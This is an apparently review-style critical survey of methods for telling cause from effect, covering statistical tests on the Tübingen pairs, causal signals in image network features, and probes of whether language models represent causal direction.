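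Methods may also score well on the benchmark by picking up patterns unrelated to how the cause produces the effect. As Brogueira and Figueiredo point out, its causes are more often discrete than its effects. This may reflect what people tend to measure. As a control, Daniušis included a rule that uses only the shape of each variable's own distribution, not how the values pair up. It was right on at least 92% of pairs in five of the artificial collections, but on only 26% of the Tübingen pairs. The opposite rule would therefore have scored about 74% there, more than every method in the table except GRCI. This isn't a good method, because nobody could have known in advance which version to use, but it shows that a score in the seventies needn't reflect anything about the mechanism connecting the two variables.

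Methods tend to do better on the pairs where they are most confident. Stienstra's method sorts the values of one variable by the other and measures how well a standard file compressor shrinks the result. Its weighted accuracy was 75% overall and 88% on the more confident half of its answers. It also needs a lot of data. Its accuracy on the longer data sets fell from 77% to chance when he kept only 30 observations from each.

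### Speed of adaptation

In 2019, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different signal, based on how well models adapt when the distribution changes. They trained one model to factorise the joint distribution from cause to effect and another from effect to cause, then let both adapt to a few examples from the changed distribution. If only the cause's distribution has changed, the first model has less to relearn. For two variables with ten values each, it has to relearn 9 numbers, while the second model has to relearn 99. They used the models' accuracy during adaptation to adjust a weight between the two directions, and in their experiments the weight moved towards the true direction.

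This method needs data from before and after a change, so a single set of observations isn't enough. It also matters which variable changed. Rémi Le Priol and colleagues analysed the method in 2020, using how far a model's parameters must move as a proxy for how long it takes to adapt. They found that the causal model has a large advantage when the cause's distribution changes, but the reversed model can adapt faster when an intervention changes the effect.

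This can happen in the clinic during its epidemic, when half the patients are ill and 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy have a fever. Suppose each model stores its three probabilities as log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), as networks commonly do. The table gives the squared distance between the old and new parameters for two changes.

| Change | Causal model | Reversed model |
|---|---|---|
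| Share of patients who are ill falls to 10% | 4.8 | 12.0 |
| A heated room gives 90% of patients a fever, whether or not they are ill | 19.3 | 14.5 |

In the second case, only one number changes in the causal model, the share of healthy patients with a fever, but it must rise from 10% to 90%. In the reversed model, all three numbers change, each by half as much in log-odds. The number of mechanisms that change therefore doesn't determine which model adapts faster. Someone who knew that the change had affected the cause could rely on adaptation speed, but they would already know which variable was the cause.

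### Speed of convergence

Tamim (2026), in *Causal Direction from Convergence Time*, claims that a single data set is enough to tell cause from effect. The method trains one network to predict Y from X and another to predict X from Y, each until its mean squared error on held-out data falls below a threshold (0.05 in the main experiments). It then infers that the faster network is the one predicting effect from cause. The preprint presents a proof for additive noise models with nonlinear, one-to-one functions, and reports 96% accuracy on the Tübingen pairs.

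The proof has serious gaps. Its first step compares an imperfect backward network, whose errors are correlated with its input, to a forward network that is approaching perfection. But an imperfect forward network can also have errors correlated with its input, and the backward network's correlation also disappears as it approaches its own best fit.

The second step is the claim that, once both variables have variance 1, the lowest achievable error is higher in the backward direction. This isn't true in general. If the mechanism is linear and r is the correlation, the lowest forward error is 1 − r². A straight line has the same error backwards, and a curve may have a lower one. In the four-value example, the errors are 0.167 forwards and 0.150 backwards. The theorem excludes linear mechanisms, but a very slightly curved mechanism would have almost the same errors as a linear one.

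The simulations are more encouraging, though they cover few mechanisms. Tamim ran 30 trials for each mechanism, with six combinations of network and training method. The method identified the causal direction correctly in all 30 trials for a sine function and all 30 for an exponential function. For Y = X³ plus noise, it was right in 26 trials when both variables were rescaled to variance 1, but in only 6 without rescaling, so it is also sensitive to the scale of measurement.

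The results for Y = X² plus noise contradict each other. One table lists all 30 trials as correct, and another lists all 10 as wrong. Tamim attributes the errors to the backward network quickly learning to predict zero, the best it can do because positive and negative values of X are equally likely. But always predicting zero leaves an error equal to the variance of X, far above the threshold, so that network should never finish training. Tamim also says that additive noise models can't identify the direction when the function isn't one-to-one. Mooij and colleagues report that they can. The direction can be identified here because, if the best prediction of X is always zero, the residual is X itself, and its size clearly depends on Y.

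The 96% on the Tübingen pairs is far above every other result here. If noise makes up more than 5% of the effect's variance, the forward network can't reach an error of 0.05, however long it trains. When neither network can reach it, both run to the 10,000-step limit and the method has no basis for choosing. Most of the pairs received scores near zero, which means the two networks took about equally long. Since nearly all of those answers were right, something other than training speed probably decided them. It may have been the order of the columns, since by Tamim's figures a rule that always gave the same answer would score 72%.

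## Do the features of image networks show which thing in the world is the cause?

The methods for telling cause from effect need only two columns of numbers, and a network's activations can supply them. If one activation in an image network tracks wheels and another tracks cars, their values across many photographs form a scatterplot, just as altitude and temperature do. The direction a method finds in that scatterplot might be the causal direction between real wheels and real cars. Two studies, from 2016 and 2022, tried this and reported success, but few researchers have followed them up.

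### The neural causation coefficient

Most methods for inferring direction look for one kind of statistical trace, such as noise that is independent of the cause. Lopez-Paz, Nishihara and colleagues (2016), in *Discovering Causal Signals in Images*, instead trained a network to learn the traces from examples. Schölkopf was one of the co-authors. Their network, the neural causation coefficient (NCC), takes a whole scatterplot as its input and works in three steps:

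1. A small network φ turns each point (x, y) into a list of 100 numbers.
2. NCC averages these lists over all m points, so the scatterplot becomes a single list of 100 numbers.
3. A second small network ψ turns the average into a number between 0 (X causes Y) and 1 (Y causes X).

As a formula:

NCC = ψ( (1/m) × sum over all points of φ(xⱼ, yⱼ) )

Averages can reveal direction if φ computes the right quantities. Means and variances don't help, because NCC rescales both variables to mean 0 and variance 1, and neither does correlation, because it is symmetric. But suppose X is normally distributed and Y is its square, rescaled. The average of x²y is about 1.4, and the average of xy² is 0. Swapping the columns swaps these two numbers, so ψ can learn which pattern goes with which direction.

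Few real pairs of variables have a known causal direction, so Lopez-Paz and colleagues generated artificial pairs. They drew each cause from a mixture of one to five normal distributions, applied a random smooth function to it, and added noise whose size varied with the cause. They trained NCC on every scatterplot twice, the second time with the columns swapped and the answer reversed.

NCC then chose the correct direction for 79% of the 100 Tübingen pairs, compared with 75% for the best earlier method, which was also partly Lopez-Paz's work. *From Dependence to Causation*, Lopez-Paz's 2016 thesis, reports that the earlier method scored 82% on a previous release with 82 pairs. NCC's four-point lead looks small next to the seven points the earlier method lost when the set of pairs changed.

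### Which features lie on the object?

To apply NCC to photographs, Lopez-Paz and colleagues first had to define when one kind of object causes another to be present. They imagine removing objects from a scene. Removing a car also removes its wheels, but the car remains if only the wheels are removed. By their definition, objects of type A cause the presence of objects of type B if removing A would make B disappear in clearly more images than the reverse.

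No collection of photographs comes with labels for these relations, so the test had to be indirect. For a given object, such as a car, they sorted a network's features in two independent ways:

- **By location:** object features respond mainly to what is inside the box that annotators drew around the car, and context features respond mainly to what is outside it.
- **By causal direction:** causal features stand for things that cause the car to be there, such as a road, and anticausal features stand for things that the car causes to be there, such as wheels.

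They predicted that anticausal features would tend to be object features, because many of the things an object causes to appear in an image are its own parts. They expected little or no link between causal features and context, since a car's surroundings contain both causes (the road) and effects (its shadow).

The experiment used ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network already trained to classify photographs. It produced 512 feature values for each of 99,309 images from a public collection covering 20 classes of object. A second network used these features to compute a score for each class. The researchers then ran NCC on the scatterplot of each feature against each class score, for a total of 512 × 20 = 10,240 scatterplots. For this test, they had also trained NCC on shuffled, unrelated columns with a target answer of ½, so that it wouldn't have to pick a direction where there was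 no association.

For each class, they took the 1% of features with the highest causal scores and the 1% with the highest anticausal scores, or about five of each. To locate a feature, they blacked out the object and measured how much the feature changed:

object ratio = sum of |value without the object − original value| / sum of |original value|

A context ratio did the same with everything except the object blacked out.

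**In all 20 classes, the top 1% of anticausal features had a higher average object ratio than the top 1% of causal features.** With the top 20%, this was true in 16 classes. Context ratios showed no consistent difference. The difference in object ratios disappeared when features were ranked by correlation with the class score instead of by NCC.

### How much does the image test show?

Nobody knows the correct answer for any of the 10,240 scatterplots, so the experiment can't check NCC's outputs directly. Because the results matched their prediction, Lopez-Paz and colleagues conclude that their hypothesis is true and that NCC distinguished causal from anticausal features. This inference is reasonable only if nothing else would make NCC give high anticausal scores to features that respond to objects.

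The shape of a feature's distribution might explain this result. A feature that responds to dogs will be low in most photographs and high in a few, regardless of causal direction. In NCC's artificial training data, causes and effects have differently shaped distributions, so NCC could have learned to rely partly on shape. In Daniušis's 2026 comparison of methods on the Tübingen pairs and artificial data, the control rule that used only the shapes of the two distributions did very well on several artificial collections. The comparison with correlation doesn't rule out this explanation, because correlation ignores shape. The training on shuffled columns doesn't rule it out either, because it trains NCC to favour neither direction when variables are unrelated, but NCC could still use shape when they are related.

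Lopez-Paz and colleagues also overstate the significance of their result. They give the probability of it arising by chance as 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, which treats the classes as 20 independent coin tosses. But all 20 tests use the same 512 features and the same photographs, and only the class score changes. If NCC ranked the same few features as most anticausal for many classes, and those features happened to respond to anything large in the foreground, a single coincidence would be counted many times. If the 20 classes behaved like five independent groups, the probability would be 1 in 32. The result for the top 20% of features is weaker even if the classes are independent, since the probability of 16 or more heads in 20 fair tosses is 0.6%. The researchers could have estimated the real probability by shuffling the features many times, using the same order for every class in each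 shuffle, and counting how often all 20 classes agreed.

Confounding is another problem. In a preliminary experiment, Lopez-Paz and colleagues ran NCC on pairs of class scores. The strongest relations included "bus causes car", "chair causes sofa" and "television causes sofa". Most of these fail the researchers' own definition of causation, because removing the television from a living room leaves the sofa where it was. The room explains the presence of both much better. NCC had no confounded pairs in its training data and no output for variables that are associated without either causing the other. Confounding could have affected the feature results too, and two scores computed from the same pixels may also rise together merely because the object is large or well lit. The researchers acknowledge that they had no control over confounding or over which scenes people chose to photograph.

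Lopez-Paz's thesis explains why the result would matter for unfamiliar inputs. Roads predict cars well in ordinary photographs, but a network that relies on them may fail to recognise a car sinking in the ocean. Anticausal features such as wheels should be more reliable there. This is the opposite of the advice to use only causes, but it fits the theory of anticausal prediction, because cars have wheels wherever they are. Neither the thesis nor the paper tests whether a classifier built on the features NCC selects would recognise the sinking car.

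### NCINet

NCC compares single numbers, but a representation usually consists of many. In *Do learned representations respect causal relationships?*, Wang and Boddeti (2022) built the Neural Causal Inference Network (NCINet), which works on whole representations. They asked whether, when one attribute of an image causes another, the representations networks learn for the two attributes show the same causal direction.

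NCINet takes the two representations of each of 100 images and decides whether X causes Y, Y causes X, or neither causes the other. "Neither" includes pairs with a hidden confounder. NCINet combines two earlier methods, NCC and RECI. One part averages over examples, as in NCC. A second part predicts each representation from the other and compares the errors, as in RECI, which takes the direction with the smaller error as causal. NCINet is also penalised for retaining information about which family of functions generated its training data, since real representations won't come from any of those families.

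Wang and Boddeti trained NCINet on artificial representations from four families of functions and tested it on a fifth, leaving out each family in turn. They adapted the older methods to give three answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score about 33%.

| Method | Linear | Quadratic | Bilinear | Spline | Neural network | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
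| NCINet | 64.2 | 81.1 | 89.7 | 71.3 | 69.5 | 75.17 |
| RECI | 42.7 | 89.7 | 92.0 | 71.5 | 60.2 | 71.43 |
| NCC | 52.6 | 83.9 | 85.7 | 77.0 | 56.6 | 71.16 |
| Bivariate fit | 34.9 | 54.8 | 53.7 | 77.8 | 38.3 | 51.88 |
| Additive noise | 31.9 | 32.5 | 32.9 | 33.7 | 33.1 | 32.81 |

NCINet has the best average but comes first in only two of the five columns. It is therefore somewhat more dependable than RECI or NCC, but it is still wrong a quarter of the time on data much like its training data.

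### Imposing a direction on images

Real photographs rarely come with known causal directions between their attributes, so Wang and Boddeti created directions by choosing which images to include. They wrote probability tables in which, for example, X causes Y, drew pairs of labels from those tables, and then picked images with matching labels. They did this with two collections:

- **3D Shapes** contains 480,000 computer-drawn scenes. The two attributes were the colour of the floor and the colour of the wall.
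- **CASIA-WebFace** contains 494,414 photographs of faces. The attributes were whether the forehead is visible and whether the mouth is open.

For each attribute, they trained a network to predict its label and used the activations just before the output as the representation. They then split the images into subsets and ran NCINet on each. **Causal consistency**, shown in the table as a percentage, is the share of subsets in which the relation inferred from the representations matches the relation imposed on the labels.

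| Relation imposed on the labels | Shapes, NCINet | Shapes, RECI | Faces, NCINet | Faces, RECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 89 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Y causes X | 94 | 21 | 82 | 0 |
| X causes Y, plus a confounder | 86 | 90 | 63 | 0 |
| Y causes X, plus a confounder | 99 | 90 | 82 | 1 |
| Neither (two versions) | 79 and 83 | 85 and 100 | 100 and 100 | 100 and 100 |

Wang and Boddeti conclude that the representations are highly consistent with the labels in most cases. NCINet's results on the shapes support this. On the faces, however, NCINet found the simplest relation, X causes Y with no confounder, in 9% of subsets, far less often than guessing would. RECI's perfect scores in the last row are uninformative because it output "neither" for almost every subset of faces.

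### Copies of labels

Even the high scores may say little about what the networks learned. Wang and Boddeti trained each representation to predict one label, so a good representation of floor colour is close to a copy of the floor-colour label:

- representation of X = X + noise
- representation of Y = Y + noise

If the noise terms are independent, only the labels link the two representations, so any asymmetry that NCINet detects was already in the labels. The experiment shows that this asymmetry can remain detectable in representations learned from images, which wasn't guaranteed. Showing that the image networks contribute anything more would require comparing NCINet's results on the representations to its results on the labels plus some noise.

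The asymmetry in the labels isn't a causal fact about the scenes either. Repainting a floor in 3D Shapes doesn't change the wall, and Wang and Boddeti acknowledge that their resampled data don't reflect the true causal relations between attributes. They used Gibbs sampling, which draws each label in turn given the current values of the others, so the dependence ran in both directions. A single direction existed only in how they wrote the probability tables, and tables written the other way could have produced the same joint distribution.

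They checked the labels with entropic causal inference, a method that assumes the noise is simpler in the true causal direction. Suppose floors come in four equally common colours, and the wall is light for the first two and dark for the others. The floor colour then determines the wall colour without any randomness, but choosing the floor colour from the wall colour takes a coin toss, so the method would infer that the floor causes the wall. But a program that chose the wall first and then tossed a coin for the floor would make the same images. So a representation that "respects" this relation is consistent with an assumption about simplicity.

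#### Unmodified faces

The results were much weaker for faces that Wang and Boddeti had not resampled. They chose two attributes that plausibly have a real causal relation, smiling and the visibility of the eyes, because people narrow their eyes when they smile. Entropic causal inference on the labels suggested that smiling affects the eyes, but only weakly. With NCINet, **about 20% of subsets gave that direction and about 80% gave no causal relation.**

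On CelebA, another dataset of faces, NCINet inferred that smiling causes narrow eyes in 82% of subsets, while NCC inferred this in 1% and RECI in none. One could read this as support, or as a sign that the answer depends on the dataset and the method. Wang and Boddeti consider CelebA unsuitable for benchmarking causal direction because its labels are very unbalanced and most are nearly independent of each other. They also say that NCINet and the competing methods perform poorly when causal relations are weak. That is a serious limitation if weak relations are typical of natural images.

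#### Overfitting

Causal consistency rose as the networks learned to predict the attributes and fell when they overfitted, fitting their training images at the expense of new ones. Wang and Boddeti take this as evidence that good representations preserve causal relations. We would expect the same pattern if representations only reflected label statistics, because an overfitted network predicts the labels of new images less accurately. However, consistency also fell somewhat on the training images, whose labels an overfitted network predicts very well, so label statistics can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps overfitting gives the representations a shape unlike anything in NCINet's artificial training data.

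### Why these directions are not directions of computation

Both studies use networks as measuring instruments. A feature that responds to wheels measures the wheels in a photograph, much as a thermometer measures temperature, and the causal claim is about the wheels themselves. In principle, people could record how much wheel and how much car each photograph contains, and NCC could analyse their notes instead.

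In the first study, the network computes the class scores from the 512 features, so changing a feature can change the score for "car", but overwriting the score afterwards changes no feature. This direction is the same for every scatterplot. If NCC were detecting the direction of computation, it should always classify the feature as the cause of the class score. Its anticausal outputs would then be errors. They make sense only as claims about cars and wheels. Lopez-Paz and colleagues likewise treat the scores as stand-ins for real objects, and they note that blacking out pixels is not an intervention on the scene.

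In the second study, the representations of floor colour and wall colour both come directly from the image, so overwriting the activations for one would not change those for the other. Intervening on activations would therefore show no causal link between them in either direction, whatever NCINet infers. Neither study tests whether the network itself represents causal direction, for example by encoding that the presence of a car causes wheels to be present.

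### Replications and successors

Yang, Hung and colleagues (2022) seem to have published the only reproduction of the 2016 image test, in a short appendix to *Treatment Learning Causal Transformer for Noisy Image Classification*. They rebuilt NCC and applied it to features from a 34-layer network, using three pairs of classes: giraffes and elephants, bicycles and motorcycles, and stop signs and fire hydrants. The anticausal features again scored higher, which suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on one particular network. But the photographs come from the same public collection, and repeating the design can't show whether NCC's directions are correct. No one appears to have independently replicated Wang and Boddeti's results.

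Some later descriptions overstate the first result. The survey *A Review and Roadmap of Deep Learning Causal Discovery* (2022) presents the causal signal in images as "proven to exist".

Other researchers took up the idea of reading causes from images with a much simpler measure. Carloni and Colantonio (2023), in *Exploiting Causality Signals in Medical Images*, wanted to improve cancer diagnosis from scans and tissue slides. An image network's feature map records how strongly a feature is present at each location. For two maps Fᵢ and Fⱼ, they define

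P(Fᵢ | Fⱼ) = (maximum of Fᵢ × maximum of Fⱼ) / (sum of Fⱼ)

and count Fᵢ as a cause of Fⱼ if P(Fᵢ | Fⱼ) is larger than P(Fⱼ | Fᵢ). The top of the fraction is the same in both cases, so the comparison depends only on the sums. The map with more total activation always counts as the cause. Their alternative formula also has a symmetric numerator, and compares a different kind of average. This is the same mistake as inferring direction from the fact that P(fever | disease) is larger than P(disease | fever), which only reflects how common each one is.

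Their diagnostic results fit this criticism. They gave extra weight to maps that counted mostly as causes or mostly as effects. On breast tissue, the two cause versions reached 91.3% and 91.1% accuracy and the two effect versions 90.7% and 91.6%, compared with 88.5% for an ordinary network. On prostate scans, the cause versions reached 71.8% and 70.3% and the effect versions 70.0% and 71.1%, compared with 68.4%. Random weights did worse than the ordinary network on both, so the choice of weights matters. But reversing the supposed causal direction made little difference, so the improvement probably doesn't come from causal direction. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) still presents these asymmetries as weak signals of causality in the scene.

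A more informative later study from Boddeti's laboratory, *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025), examined what happens to representations under an actual intervention. Its artificial data consist of points arranged like a windmill. A yes-or-no variable A determines which blade a point is on, and a second variable B determines its distance from the centre. A causes B, and B normally equals A. The intervention sets B by a coin toss, which does not change A.

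They trained a network to predict both variables from 39,600 ordinary points and 400 points with the intervention. It predicted A correctly for 99.97% of new ordinary points but only 58.56% of new points with the intervention. Always giving the more common answer would have scored about 60%. The network had learned to infer A largely from B, because distance is easier to read than the curved blades. The intervention made A and B independent, but the dependence between the network's representations of them was still 0.79, on a scale where 0 means independent.

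Giving the 400 intervention points as much weight in training as all the others raised accuracy on such points to 68.65% and lowered it to 93.24% on ordinary ones. The dependence fell to 0.54. In this example, setting the effect changes the network's representation of the cause, which should not happen if the representations follow the causal direction between A and B. A test on ordinary points alone would not have revealed the failure, because on those points the representation of A predicts A almost perfectly.

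## Do language models represent which of two things is the cause?

Unlike photographs of cars and wheels, text often states which of two things causes the other. A language model, which is a network trained to predict the next word, learns from sentences such as "smoking causes cancer" and from reports of trials in which researchers gave some patients a drug and others a placebo. The model could therefore store what causes what without ever inferring a causal direction from data.

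### What text can teach

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argue that language models answer causal questions correctly only by repeating causal statements from their training text. Their example is the correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates, which probably reflects wealth. A model couldn't learn from records of chocolate and laureates alone that eating more chocolate would win a country no extra prizes, but it could learn this from a sentence explaining that wealth drives both.

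They conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, the fact was in its training text and repeating it minimised the training error. They concede that most of what a proof would require is infeasible or extremely difficult. The conjecture also leaves open whether models represent which of two things is the cause, because they could have learned that representation from text, just as most people know that smoking causes cancer only because they read or heard it.

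The conjecture implies that models should fail when no training text contains the answer. One of the paper's own tests counts against this. It gave models short causal chains about invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, and asked what caused what. GPT-3 got every question wrong, but GPT-4 answered all six correctly. Guessing would achieve that one time in 64, so GPT-4 presumably used the directions stated in the prompt.

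Language models are trained to minimise the next-word loss, which adds up −log P(word | earlier words) over a text. Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance*, argues that this loss doesn't distinguish between forward and backward text, because reversing every text gives an equivalent training problem. For a perfect predictor, the total loss is the same from either end of the text, because the word probabilities multiply to the same joint probability in both directions.

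Sahasrabudhe goes further, claiming that real networks should learn equally well from reversed text. But in the proof, the network reads the reversed text from last word to first, which is the original order. A network that read the reversed text from its first word would have to make different predictions, which might be harder. The paper reports no experiments.

The symmetry relates two different collections of text, so it also doesn't prevent a model from learning causal direction from statements. In ordinary English, "smoking causes cancer" is much more common than "cancer causes smoking", so a model lowers its loss by giving the first a higher probability. Sahasrabudhe accepts that a model can learn a direction from its data or from additional training signals.

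The order in which people mention things is a less reliable guide, since patients often start with their symptoms. *Inferring Causal Relations between Two Sequences of Events with Language Models* (2026) nevertheless proposes a method based on order. For two sequences of events X and Y, it uses a language model to compute −log P(X) − log P(Y | X), repeats this with X and Y swapped, and takes the order with the lower score as the causal one. The method assumes that one sequence causes the other. It could get the direction wrong if most writers mention a fever before the illness that caused it.

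### Naming the cause from variable names

Researchers often test language models on causal direction without giving them any data. As *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2024) describes, they give the model only two names, such as "altitude" and "temperature", and ask whether one causes the other. In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported high accuracy on the Tübingen pairs with this approach, although the same pairs are hard for statistical methods even with the measurements.

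Zečević and colleagues reply that such scores are meaningless. They point to pair 85, the week of a measurement and the protein content of a cow's milk, and note that the benchmark's creators don't guarantee that its labels are correct. But a model that reliably names altitude as the cause has some record of that direction, wherever it came from. The pairs are public, so a model may have seen the answers, and the scores aren't evidence that it can infer direction from measurements.

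In their own experiments, they asked language models about every pair of variables in six known causal graphs, in both orders and with five wordings. They describe the predictions as noisy, but this is partly because of the scoring. Three of the wordings are only about whether two things are related, as in "Are X and Y causally related?", so "yes" is correct in both orders. The published averages for altitude and temperature imply that Luminous, a model from the German company Aleph Alpha, answered all ten questions as intended, saying yes to all six about relatedness and naming altitude as the cause for both directional wordings. The scoring still counted three of its five graphs (one per wording) as wrong, because it compared every answer with a one-way arrow. GPT-4 got the direction wrong with one wording, and GPT-3 said yes to only one of the ten questions. Luminous was much less accurate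 on larger graphs, where it often said yes to almost everything.

The wording of the question therefore affects the result, which is a reason to look inside the model. Zečević and colleagues tried this with sentence embeddings, vectors that each represent a whole sentence. They took 16,567 cause-effect pairs from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, and wrote each one as a sentence in both directions. They classified a new causal claim by finding the stored sentence whose embedding had the highest cosine similarity to the claim's. In one case, a correct claim that driving style affects fuel consumption matched the reversed fact "lack of fuel causes driving". They suggest that the embeddings may not encode causal direction. But two sentences about driving and fuel will be similar whichever way the causation runs, so the nearest neighbour mostly reflects the topic. A small part of the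 embedding could still encode direction, and finding it would require a probe trained to detect it.

### Causal Tongue-Tie

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, trained a probe on language models' activations. They took questions from CLadder, a benchmark of short stories with causal questions, and focused on 80 "anti-commonsense" items, whose stories contradict everyday knowledge, for example by saying that smoking prevents lung cancer. They paired each prompt with a second one that asked instead whether the effect causes the cause.

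The linear probe read the activations at the last word of the prompt. Ding and Zhang trained it only on stories that agree with common sense, then tested it on stories that don't. Across nine models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters, **the probe's accuracy was at least 0.969, while the models' yes-or-no answers scored between 0.350 and 0.525.** The probe also scored at least 0.919 at two layers fixed in advance. Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the causal direction supported by the story but rely on common sense when they answer.

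The models don't seem to have been relying on common sense, since they would then have done well on questions where common sense is right. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the model family Ding and Zhang studied most, was correct on only 53.7% of the commonsense items, compared with 50.0% of the anti-commonsense ones. Two other models answered yes to all 80 anti-commonsense questions.

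#### Direction, polarity or word order?

The probe may have learned something other than causal direction. A test that could tell the difference would need all four of these combinations:

| Story | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Disease causes fever | Does disease cause fever? | Yes |
| Disease causes fever | Does fever cause disease? | No |
| Fever causes disease | Does disease cause fever? | No |
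| Fever causes disease | Does fever cause disease? | Yes |

In the paired prompts, as in the first two rows, the story stays the same and the question changes, so a probe could separate the prompts by the question's word order or by whether the answer is yes. To show that a model records the story's causal direction, a probe would have to separate the first two rows from the last two. Ideally it would do so before the question appears, and for stories that mention the effect first.

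Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their labels are partly confounded with question format. The published figures suggest this confound matters a lot. Several models have a probe accuracy of 0.994, which matches 159 correct out of 160 but no possible score out of 80. The probe's score therefore seems to include both questions in each pair, while the models' score covers only one. If so, the two accuracies don't measure the same task. A control with random labels shows that the probe isn't just memorising topics, but it doesn't resolve the confound, because it gave both questions in a pair the same label.

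The smoking example also changes the sign of an effect, not its direction. If smoking prevents cancer, it still affects cancer, so common sense is still right about which variable affects the other. Ding and Zhang treat "yes" as the right answer in this example, but someone told that smoking prevents cancer could reasonably answer "no" when asked whether it causes cancer. This could explain why Qwen 7B scored 26.3% when asked "Did c cause e?" but 98.8% when choosing between c → e and e → c.

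The wording controls rule out some simpler explanations. For Qwen 14B, the probe accepted genuine causal relations stated without a causal verb, and rejected claims of the form "a causes b" when the evidence contradicted them. But with an older set of templates, it accepted a direct causal link in all 20 stories where the two things only shared a common cause.

Ding and Zhang then wrote six new families of items to separate direct causation from confounding and mere correlation. Two of the families had matching observations, so only information about interventions distinguished causation from confounding. On these 24-item families, the probe and the model's answers were both right every time. **The best-controlled items therefore showed no gap between the probe and the answers.** When the researchers trained the probe without either matched family, its accuracy on the causal one fell to 0.083,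 while the model still answered every question correctly.

The probe also depended on phrasing. Probes trained separately on each of five templates scored at least 0.95 on their own template but averaged 0.672 on the others, and one trained on passive sentences scored 0.500 on the original wording. When transferred to another benchmark, which uses invented names, probes scored 0.844 and 0.913 on two sets of questions at layer 24, but only 0.506 and 0.606 at layer 16. Ding and Zhang chose layer 24 after seeing the transfer results. Because the names are invented, memorised facts about the world cannot explain the high scores, but polarity or word order still could.

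#### Changing the activations

Ding and Zhang tested whether Qwen 7B uses the information the probe detects. They took the direction in activation space along which paired questions differed most, removed it at the last block of layers, and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities still differed between the two questions in a pair. Over 30 pairs, **removing the direction erased 96.3% of this difference**, while removing a random direction had almost no effect.

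This result is less impressive than it sounds, because removing the direction should make the outputs more alike whatever the difference is about. The researchers chose the direction that carried the largest difference between paired questions, and they removed it at the last block, which is followed only by the output step. Removing a direction obtained in the same way from questions about invented things eliminated only 31.7% of the difference, which is evidence against a single, general record of causal direction.

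Pushing the activations along the direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. Ding and Zhang note that 80 items are too few to detect effects smaller than about ten points. The push towards a typical commonsense value was also small, because commonsense items averaged 26.3 along the direction and the others averaged 24.1.

Activation patching had a larger effect. For 42 questions that the model had answered wrongly, the researchers replaced the final activations with those from a similar commonsense question that it had answered correctly. This corrected 24 answers (57.1%), compared with 13 when the activations came from a random question. But the final activations completely determine the next word, so the patched model gives the answer to the question they came from. If that answer is also right for the original question, the patch corrects the error, even if the activations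 contain nothing about causation beyond a yes or a no.

### Learning the sign of an effect

Ding and Zhang used existing models, so they couldn't control what evidence those models had learned from. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, trained models with about 26 million parameters from scratch on artificial data. In each test world, raising X raises Y, but a hidden confounder raises X and lowers Y, so someone who only observed the world would see Y fall as X rises. Xun uses "causal direction" to mean the sign of X's effect, and so tests the models on whether X raises or lowers Y, not on which of them is the cause.

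Xun gave models four observational records from a world and had them predict Y after someone set X to a given value. As the share of training questions about interventions rose from 0 to 100%, the slope of the predictions went from −0.169 to −0.384, although the correct slope was positive. Xun concludes that the models learned the size of the effect from interventions and copied its sign from the observations in the prompt. But the steeper slope was further from the correct one, so the models may just have followed the observed correlation more strongly.

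The next comparison is more informative. Xun trained three models entirely on questions about interventions, with different records in their prompts, and tested each on the same 50 worlds:

| Records in the prompt | Correct sign | Nearly flat | Reversed sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and experiments on X | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Experiments on X only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

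Even a perfect reader of the experimental records would get the sign wrong in about 9% of worlds, because each record is noisy. The four reversals in the last row are consistent with this, but the 19 in the middle row are far too many for noise to explain. When Xun removed the observations from that model's prompts, its predictions mostly had the correct sign, without any retraining. In another test, adding observations to the prompt gradually increased the reversals, from 1 of 37 worlds with one observation to 11 with four. So the model had learned to use experiments, but observations in the prompt interfered.

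The 41 correct answers overstate how well the third model used the evidence, because X's effect was positive in every training and test world. In worlds adapted from CLadder, the model gave the wrong sign for 24 of 27 negative effects. Xun then retrained it with positive and negative effects, and in new worlds of the same kind its slopes averaged 74% of the true ones. The equivalent model with observations in its prompts learned almost nothing from the experiments. Models trained on ordinary text may have the same problem, because that text mixes reports of correlations with reports of trials.

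None of these models had to infer which variable was the cause, because the questions specified an intervention on X. A test of causal direction would also set Y and check that the model's prediction for X stays the same.

### Can concept vectors point from cause to effect?

Research on the geometry of concepts uses "causal" in another sense. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) studies the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in a model's vector space. If it does, the step from the vector for "king" to the vector for "queen" should resemble the steps between other male and female words. A language model turns the text so far into a vector λ and has a vector γ for each possible next word. The probability that a word comes next is proportional to exp(λ·γ).

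They call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Gender and language are separable, because "king" and "queen" both have French equivalents. Moving λ along the gender direction should make female words more likely without making French more likely. This claim is about how the model's internal variables affect its output, not about whether one concept causes the other in the world.

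To compare concepts, Park and colleagues define a "causal inner product", under which separable concepts are perpendicular. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes how to compute it by adjusting for the covariance Σ of the word vectors. For concept vectors u and v, this amounts to

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀΣ⁻¹v = vᵀΣ⁻¹u

The causal inner product of two concepts is the same in either order, so, like cosine similarity, it can't show which concept is the cause. A value near zero doesn't rule out causation either. For example, people can have a disease with or without a fever, and a fever with or without the disease, so the two concepts are separable and their inner product should be zero, even though the disease causes the fever.

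Some surveys describe this work in ways that are easy to misunderstand. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) files it under "linear representations of causality", and *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) says it gives directions in the model "a clear causal interpretation". The arrows in these studies run from one value of a concept to another, such as from male to female or from English to French, rather than from a cause to its effect.

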